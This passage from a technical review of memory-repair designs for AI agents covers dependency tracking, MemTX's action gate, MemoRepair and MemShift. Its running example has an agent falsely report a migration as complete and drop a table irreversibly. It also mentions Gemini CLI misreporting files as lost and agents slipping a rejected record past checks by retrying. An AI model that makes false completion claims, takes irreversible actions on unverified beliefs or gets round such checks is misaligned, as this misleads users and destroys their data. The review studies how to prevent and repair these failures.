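| Without the counterfactual question | 65.9% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Without the check for other support | 68.2% | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Marking every record reached as stale | 62.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% |
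| Without propagation | 45.6% | 7.0% | 58.0% |
| CUPMem | 64.3% | 10.6% | 29.6% |

Withdrawing every record that a change could reach caught slightly more of the invalid records, but it wrongly withdrew a quarter of the valid ones. PACMI's rule is gentler because it marks records "needs verification" and leaves them available, but it also assumes that every record within a change's reach is affected. Anand's results on code changes count against that assumption too, because most of the claims that a change could reach were still true.

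StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grew from 6.9 points when one link separated the change from the affected record to 26.0 points at three or more links. That fits the theory, since a distant record is less likely to resemble the new evidence. But there were only ten to fifteen cases at each distance. Only four cases involved surviving support, so the large effect of removing the check for it is surprising. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran no significance tests and had lost the record of how many times they ran each version. They also left out their results on whether agents took the right action, because they couldn't reconstruct them. The benchmark is good evidence that checking for other support can matter, but not good evidence of how much it would matter in real work.

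### Checking the next thing an agent says

PACMI and StateGraph change the status of old records when new evidence arrives. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks what an agent is about to say against earlier claims in the conversation.

A language model called the Interpreter classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, supporting, undermining or revising, and names the records involved. A conventional program then updates a map that stores what each claim depends on and labels each claim active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. The agent's next statement counts as grounded if its matching record is active or resolved, and so is every record it depends on, directly or indirectly.

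When V arrives, the Interpreter should classify it as a revision of M, and the program then labels M "abandoned". B and D are still labeled "active". But if the agent proposes to drop the old table, the program goes from D to M, finds that M has been abandoned, and flags the proposal. This protection works only if the check is run, because anyone who reads only D's label will think the permission still stands.

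T fails this check if one record lists both B and L beneath it, because everything beneath a record must stand. The "support" operation adds evidence to the same list, so an extra reason for a claim makes it easier to defeat. If the agent stated T once based on the billing job and again based on the ledger, the program would hold two records, and the second would pass. Someone still has to match the agent's sentence to the right record, and the paper's proofs assume that this match is correct.

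Reversing a correction is also awkward. If the row count turns out to be faulty, no operation can make M active again. The agent has to assert the claim again, which creates a new record, but B and D still point to the abandoned one, so they would need new records too. Doyle's program would reactivate all three automatically.

He and colleagues tested whether the map helps models answer questions after facts change. On ReviseQA, which edits a set of premises seven times and asks about a conclusion after each edit, GPT-4o answered all seven questions correctly in 16.1% of scenarios unaided, 24.2% with ordinary retrieval and 34.8% with the map. The updates in that comparison came from the benchmark's structured edits. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text instead, results across five models changed by at most about two percentage points.

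The edits in ReviseQA are explicit, so they are fairly easy to extract. BEAM, a set of long open-ended conversations, is a harder test, and the Interpreter always worked from raw text on it. When a relevant premise had changed, the average score was 0.249 with the map, compared with 0.202 with retrieval. The map made no significant difference when every premise still held.

These tests measure whether the map gives a model better evidence for its answers. They don't measure how often the check correctly flags an agent's next statement, which is what an agent would need before dropping a database table.

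### Who supplies the links

He and colleagues also tested the search for affected claims on 64 scenarios from investigation files. Following every link found exactly the right claims in all 64, while stopping after one link did so in only 13. The files supplied the links, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the search works, as in PACMI's benchmark. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain, so following links is easy once someone has recorded them.

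Wang, Liu and colleagues say their work lacks the decisive experiment, a comparison of true, model-written and deliberately damaged links. Retinraj made a similar comparison with a different system. With true links, plans were fully correct 98% of the time with one model and 100% with the other, well above the results with links the models had extracted. *ConvMemory v3* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. With links predicted by a trained program, its system correctly marked 68–80% of the outdated records in artificial chains, fewer than with true links.

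An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by recording its sources as it works. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair system that uses the sources each step cited to determine what that step depends on. If a claim cites both a faulty memory and an unaffected tool result, the system keeps the claim, so it would keep T because of L.

But the system treats any one unaffected source as enough support. It would keep a plan that fixes both a destination and a budget even if the only unaffected source concerned the destination. In the migration, permission to send the monthly bills needs both B and T, yet the system could keep that permission with only T. PACMI makes the opposite mistake by treating every source as essential. Doyle's justifications avoid both mistakes because they record which reasons must hold together to support a belief.

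## MemTX and MemoRepair: repairing records and actions after a retraction

In the migration example, suppose the agent dropped the old table on Monday, told the user the job was complete, and sent the monthly bills that night. On Wednesday somebody counts the rows and finds only 9,400 of the 10,000 orders. The agent can withdraw M (the script copied all the orders) and every conclusion that depended on it. But that doesn't restore the table, recall the bills, or correct the report the user still believes.

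Database designers have long had methods for correcting mistakes they could not erase. MemTX and MemoRepair, two designs from 2026, adapt some of these methods to an agent's memory.

### Compensation and sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that all become permanent if the transaction commits and are all undone if it aborts. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, singled out "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo. A system should hold these back until the transaction commits. After that, it can correct a mistake only by running another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. For example, an employer who has underpaid somebody pays the difference.

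This works for jobs that last seconds, but a job that lasts hours would keep other programs waiting for the records it has locked. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

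The job has to be divisible into steps, and somebody has to write a compensation for each one. Each step can also commit before the saga does, so other programs may use its results while the saga is still running (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992, *ACTA*).

Compensation doesn't always restore the original state. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace describe a customer who cancels a book order after the shop has arranged delivery. The shop may charge a fee if it can still stop the shipment. Otherwise, it can only apologise. Compensations usually run in the reverse order of the original steps, and if one fails, a human operator takes over.

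The migration fits this pattern. The agent copied the orders, switched the billing job, dropped the old table and reported success. It would undo these steps in reverse order by correcting its report, restoring the table from a backup, switching the billing job back and deleting the copied rows. It has to restore the table before switching the billing job back because the job can't read a missing table.

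But a saga would not have started any of this by itself, because it compensates when a step fails, and the copy returned exit code 0. In the usual life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensation as each step completes and discards them all when the whole job succeeds. The false completion claim would therefore have made the system discard its compensations two days before anybody needed them. An agent would need a design that keeps compensations after a job ends, as some do.

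A saga would also undo too much, since nothing is wrong with the 9,400 rows that arrived. The system needs dependency links to undo only what relied on the mistake. Gray describes an early proposal by Charles Davies and Lawrence Bjork for a ledger that recorded which transactions had used which values, so that a correction could reach each transaction that had relied on a mistake. The bookkeeping and expected poor performance discouraged most people who looked at it.

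### How MemTX admits a record

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) separates writing a record from committing to it. Each record includes its source, the writer's confidence, a period of validity, permissions, and links to the records it came from. A record can move from raw to tentative, validated, committed and finally action-safe. It can also be quarantined, superseded or revoked.

A new record starts as tentative, inside a transaction that works from a snapshot of the memory. MemTX then runs four checks before committing it:

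1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
2. **Validity.** The record's period of validity must include the current time.
3. **Conflict.** If another record about the same attribute was committed after the snapshot, MemTX rejects the new one as out of date. Otherwise the source with more authority wins. If two different sources have equal authority, the new record goes into quarantine for the user to review.
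4. **Dependencies.** The record must not rest, directly or indirectly, on anything awaiting withdrawal.

A record becomes action-safe only if it also belongs to a transaction that the harness has marked as having effects outside the system.

M would probably pass all four checks. The agent was confident, the exit code was real, and no other record contradicted M on Monday. A record is "action-safe" if it passes these checks, none of which involves counting the rows.

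### The gate before irreversible actions

MemTX also runs an action gate before any irreversible tool call. The gate blocks the call if the memory contains a tentative record from outside the transaction's snapshot, including one that the agent has written but not yet committed. If the transaction has outside effects, the gate also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record.

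If a sub-agent had been counting the rows on Monday and had stored a tentative result, the gate would have blocked the drop until that result was settled. This resembles Gray's rule of holding back real actions until commitment. If nobody had been counting, the gate would have allowed the drop. Li and colleagues require only that an action-safe record exists, so the record doesn't have to concern the old table. A better gate for this case would follow the links from D (the agent may drop the old table) and require a fresh row count before allowing the deletion.

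Strict gates can also reduce performance. When Li and colleagues applied the strictest setting to every transaction while the records in memory were not yet action-safe, agents lost 13 to 17 of 56 difficult test cases, mostly because they could no longer read records they needed.

### Repair by type

On Wednesday the row count, V, arrives. If the counting tool has more authority than the script, V supersedes M. If they have equal authority, V goes into quarantine and M stays committed. The gate checks for tentative records, not quarantined ones, so a disputed count might not block another deletion.

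Superseding M also doesn't start a repair. Li and colleagues list only two events that do, aborting a transaction and revoking a committed record, so the agent has to revoke M explicitly. MemTX then follows the links onward and treats each record according to its type.

| Type of record | What MemTX does | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it | B, D, K and T |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until somebody rebuilds it | The handover summary |
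| Reversible action | Logs a compensation | Switching the billing job |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as leaked | Dropping the table, sending the bills, telling the user |

B is the permission to let billing read the new table, and K is the permission to send the bills. The ledger still supports T, the monthly total, but MemTX revokes T because it doesn't check for other support. Revocation is final, so if the count turns out to be faulty, the agent has to write these beliefs again.

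The log entry for the billing job records an obligation to switch the job back, but MemTX doesn't carry it out. MemTX classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, but a company can restore a dropped table only until its backup expires, so the right classification can change from one day to the next. Like the other systems that follow links, MemTX can't repair a record whose origin the agent never declared.

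### What 5.5 million states establish

Li and colleagues used a program to explore all 5,530,160 states that their software could reach within ten steps, using up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. In every state, the gate followed its rules, every record derived from a retracted record was inactive, and every action derived from a retracted record had a log entry. Their checks had earlier exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction left some dependent records untouched.

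The search used a reduced version of the system, with two risk levels and two types of record, though random tests covered the rest. More importantly, the guarantee concerns record-keeping. The migration satisfies it if the agent's log correctly lists the dropped table and the wrong bills as leaked, even if nobody restores the table or corrects the bills. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the beliefs behind an action were true, or that they were the ones that passed the checks.

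The team then wrote 90 cases with simulated tools, such as refunds and outgoing email. Sixty contain a trap, and the other thirty are legitimate tasks, included to penalise systems that block too much. Across five models, agents using MemTX succeeded in 75.6% to 95.6% of cases. MemTX beat all eight alternatives with four of the models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it was in a statistical tie for first place. In 24 refund episodes, no agent using MemTX took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while agents using the alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes.

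Li and colleagues designed these cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so its lead over other systems is weaker evidence than the results of removing parts of MemTX. Removing the cascade reduced success by about eleven points. Replacing repair by type with simply revoking everything did not change success. The benefit of repair by type is its log of compensations and leaks, but no case tested whether anybody acted on that log. The main runs with language models never used the requirement for an action-safe record.

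The harder set of 56 cases exposed failures that matter for completion claims. In one group, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, and every system failed every time. In another, a false tool result led to an irreversible action before there was a commit for the gate to inspect. MemTX handled only 60% of that group in scripted runs, and the example of the exit code followed by the dropped table closely resembles these cases. Agents could also get a rejected, outdated record accepted by retrying in a new transaction, because the new snapshot already contained the newer record.

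*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a separate system from MemTX, might have kept M out of memory. It accepts a new value only if all the value's words appear, in the same order, in the evidence cited for it. An exit code doesn't contain the words "All orders copied", so it couldn't support M. But M would pass if the agent cited its own message to the user, because MemTxn doesn't check whether the source is true. When an outside detector triggers recovery, MemTxn restores a saved snapshot of the whole visible memory. That would also discard a ledger check that the agent had recorded after the snapshot.

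### MemoRepair withdraws first and rebuilds later

Revoking everything downstream leaves an agent with little to work from. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, published in May, concentrate on what the agent can safely get back. When a source record is deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a new software interface, MemoRepair proceeds as follows:

1. Withdraw the source and everything derived from it, so that the agent can't use any of it during the repair.
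2. Find a way to rebuild each derived record. A program can rerun a computation, a model can rewrite a summary from the remaining sources, and further training can repair a skill stored in a model's weights. If none of these is possible, the record stays out.
3. Choose which records are worth rebuilding.
4. Rebuild them, starting with those that others need, and validate each new version.
5. Republish a record only if it passes and every rebuilt record it needs has passed too.

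In the migration, T would disappear with the others in step 1, but MemoRepair could rebuild it from the ledger, which is outside the cascade. MemTX would only revoke it.

When affected records are withdrawn first, the agent temporarily loses some valid ones. Keeping them all available during the repair is worse if an irreversible action is pending. When Zhao and colleagues removed this barrier, the repair took about half as long, but the agent could use every affected record throughout.

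### Choosing what to rebuild

For the choice in step 3, let *xᵢ* be 1 if MemoRepair rebuilds record *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Each record has a value *wᵢ* and a cost *cᵢ*, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. MemoRepair maximises

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* − λ Σ *cᵢxᵢ*

subject to two conditions. *xᵢ* must be 0 if the record can't be rebuilt, and *xᵢ* ≤ *xⱼ* whenever record *i* needs record *j*.

Suppose three records in the migration depended on M: a list of the orders in the new table, a guide to billing from it, and the handover summary. The guide and the summary both need a correct list. The numbers in this example are invented, except for λ = 0.3, which is the value in the paper's main tests.

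| Record | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order list | 2 | 20 | −4 | Nothing else in the cascade |
| Billing guide | 6 | 10 | +3 | Order list |
| Handover summary | 5 | 10 | +2 | Order list |

Rebuilding the list alone scores −4, the list and guide −1, and the list and summary −2. Rebuilding all three scores +1, so that is the best choice. A method that judged each record separately would reject the list, leaving the guide and summary without the record they depend on.

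With three records, anyone can check every combination. With thirty there are over a billion, so Zhao and colleagues convert the problem into finding a minimum cut in a network, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Think of the network as pipes running from a start to an end:

- From the start, a pipe of capacity 3 goes to the guide and one of capacity 2 goes to the summary.
- From the order list, a pipe of capacity 4 goes to the end.
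- From the guide and the summary, pipes of unlimited capacity go to the list.

A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the start from the end. Its size is the total capacity of those pipes, and the records still connected to the start are the ones to rebuild. Cutting both pipes at the start gives a cut of size 5 and means rebuilding nothing. Cutting the pipe at the end gives a cut of size 4 and means rebuilding all three records. Rebuilding the list with only the guide corresponds to a cut of size 4 + 2 = 6, and rebuilding it with only the summary corresponds to 4 + 3 = 7. The smallest cut is therefore 4, and the best score is the sum of the positive values minus that cut, 5 − 4 = 1. A minimum cut never includes a pipe with unlimited capacity, so the prerequisites of a selected record are always selected too.

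If the company has no backup, nobody can work out which orders are missing, so the order list can't be rebuilt reliably. The list, the guide and the summary then all stay withdrawn.

### Why MemoRepair's exposure is zero

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on memories built from two benchmarks, ToolBench for software tools and MemoryArena for long tasks that span sessions. They ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, on the same material. After a source record became invalid, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records were still available to agents using those systems, compared with 0% for agents using MemoRepair.

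MemoRepair's 0% follows from its design and the test conditions, so it isn't an empirical discovery. The test defines the affected records as those the links reach and assumes that all the links are present, and MemoRepair withdraws every record they reach. A policy that withdraws the same records and never rebuilds anything also scores 0%. The other six systems had no operation for withdrawing a cascade, so their high figures mainly confirm that ordinary updating doesn't withdraw all the affected records.

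When Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected records stayed available, rising to 61.8% when they deleted 5%. The formula for a broken chain gives similar figures if each record depends on about 19 links being present. Missing links did less damage to Tether on FALLOUT, where the chains were much shorter.

The rebuilding results are more informative about the method. After corrections, MemoRepair republished 45.1% of the records it could attempt to rebuild on ToolBench and 33.1% on MemoryArena. After deletions on MemoryArena, it republished only 5.1%, because most records needed the deleted source. Across both benchmarks, it recovered over 90% of what an attempt to rebuild everything did, at 57% to 76% of the cost. The tests measured task performance with a score calculated from which records were missing or stale, so they don't show whether agents finished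 more work.

Validating only a record's format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and validating it against earlier tasks had a rate of 29.8%. MemoRepair's full set of checks let through no bad records in the test, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a record can pass them and still be wrong in a later situation.

### Detecting a stale record is not repairing it

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measures these two steps separately. In its simulated worlds, an assistant stores values that a model has worked out from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. The person defines an important contact as someone they have had a certain number of one-off meetings with in a certain period, then changes the definition.

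One version of their memory never detected the change, and 7.5% of its answers about the affected values were right. Another detected nearly every change and had its model work out the value again, but 6.7% of its answers were right. Scoring only the answers would make the two versions look about equal, although the first failed at detection and the second at repair.

Xu and colleagues express the share of changed items that a memory gets right as

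(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

where *m* is the share of changes it misses, *r* is the share of re-derived items it gets right, and *a* is the share of the other changed items that it gets right anyway. With the same repair method, perfect detection beats no detection by *r* − *a*. Here that is 6.7 − 7.5, or slightly less than nothing. When a program recomputed the values exactly, *r* was 100% and *a* was 61.8%, so detection was worth about 38 points.

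The four open-weight models tested correctly re-derived at most 25% of the changed values that depended on a definition, while exact recomputation got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% when it received every relevant record and 50.0% when it received only a selection, but a single answer could take over 44,000 tokens. Most of the models did much better on facts they could read directly from a record. In the migration, an agent should therefore count the missing orders with a database query rather than ask a model to estimate the number from notes.

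The tests also showed that linking a memory only to the records a model cited leaves a gap. After records changed, memories with such links missed 16.9% of the changed items, mostly because a new record had become relevant since the model wrote its answer. Repairing the migration could cause the same failure. Suppose the agent listed the unpaid orders on Tuesday and linked the list to those orders. When the agent restores the 600 missing orders, some of them belong on the list, but no link connects them to it. The agent would have to record that the list also depends on the rule "all unpaid orders in the new table".

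### Correcting the people who were told

MemTX would log the agent's report to the user as leaked, but this wouldn't notify the user. In the model of Icard and colleagues, a speaker has a separate duty to correct each statement to each listener, but only if the speaker thinks the listener would still find the statement credible. An agent can meet this duty only if it has recorded whom it told. If it posted "migration complete" in a team channel and emailed the same claim to the finance department, it must send a correction to both.

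The model covers only the speaker's direct listeners. If the user has passed the claim on to an auditor, the agent may not know, so it should at least ask the user to forward the correction. A system such as MemTX could help by linking each message to the claims in it and treating the correction as an unfinished task.

The model is less helpful when an agent loses its evidence without learning the truth, as when the script turns out to return exit code 0 every time. In the model, a belief is either held or not held, and the only correction an agent can send is that the statement is false. With that correction, the agent might replace one unsupported claim with another, as Gemini CLI did when it declared files lost that it had only failed to find. The agent should instead report that nobody has verified the copy.

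If only consequences count, an agent need not make a correction that comes too late to help, but the agent often can't tell whether it is too late. The user may be about to delete the backup, or may know of a copy the agent can't access.

### The migration after Wednesday

Suppose the company has a backup from Sunday night. All 600 missing orders date from earlier months, so the monthly total is right, as the ledger indicated. But each bill also lists the customer's unpaid earlier orders, and 40 of the missing orders were unpaid. Staff added notes to three of the missing orders on Monday morning, before the migration.

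The agent should first tell the user that the earlier report was wrong and that nobody should delete the backup. This message was also the first compensation in the saga's reverse order. The agent should then pause the billing job and withdraw the records that depended on M, before another agent acts on them.

Next, the agent restores the backup as a separate table. Customers have been placing orders in the new table since Monday, so restoring over it would destroy valid data. Gray describes the same requirement for long transactions, where undoing one must leave later changes by others in place. The agent switches the billing job back to the restored table to recalculate Monday's bills, and copies the 600 orders into the new table. It then compares the order numbers in the two tables, because the row counts could match even if one order were missing and another duplicated.

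| Item | What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| M | Marks it as never true and links it to the row count | Withdrawn |
| D | Withdraws the permission, which a later deletion would need afresh | Withdrawn |
| T | Confirms that the ledger check did not use the new table | Kept |
| Billing job | Points it at the restored table, then at the new one after the comparison | Switched back during the repair |
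| 600 missing orders | Copies them from the backup | Restored |
| B and the handover summary | Derives them again from the comparison | Rebuilt |
| 40 incomplete bills | Sends corrected versions | Compensated |
| The user and anyone else who received the claim | Explains what was wrong and what has changed | Reported |
| Monday's notes on three orders | Searches for another copy and finds none | Lost |

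No change to the agent's memory can bring back the three notes, which existed only in the old table. The agent could have saved them only by counting the rows before dropping the table. Its final message to the user should name the three orders, because "everything has been restored" would be another false completion claim.
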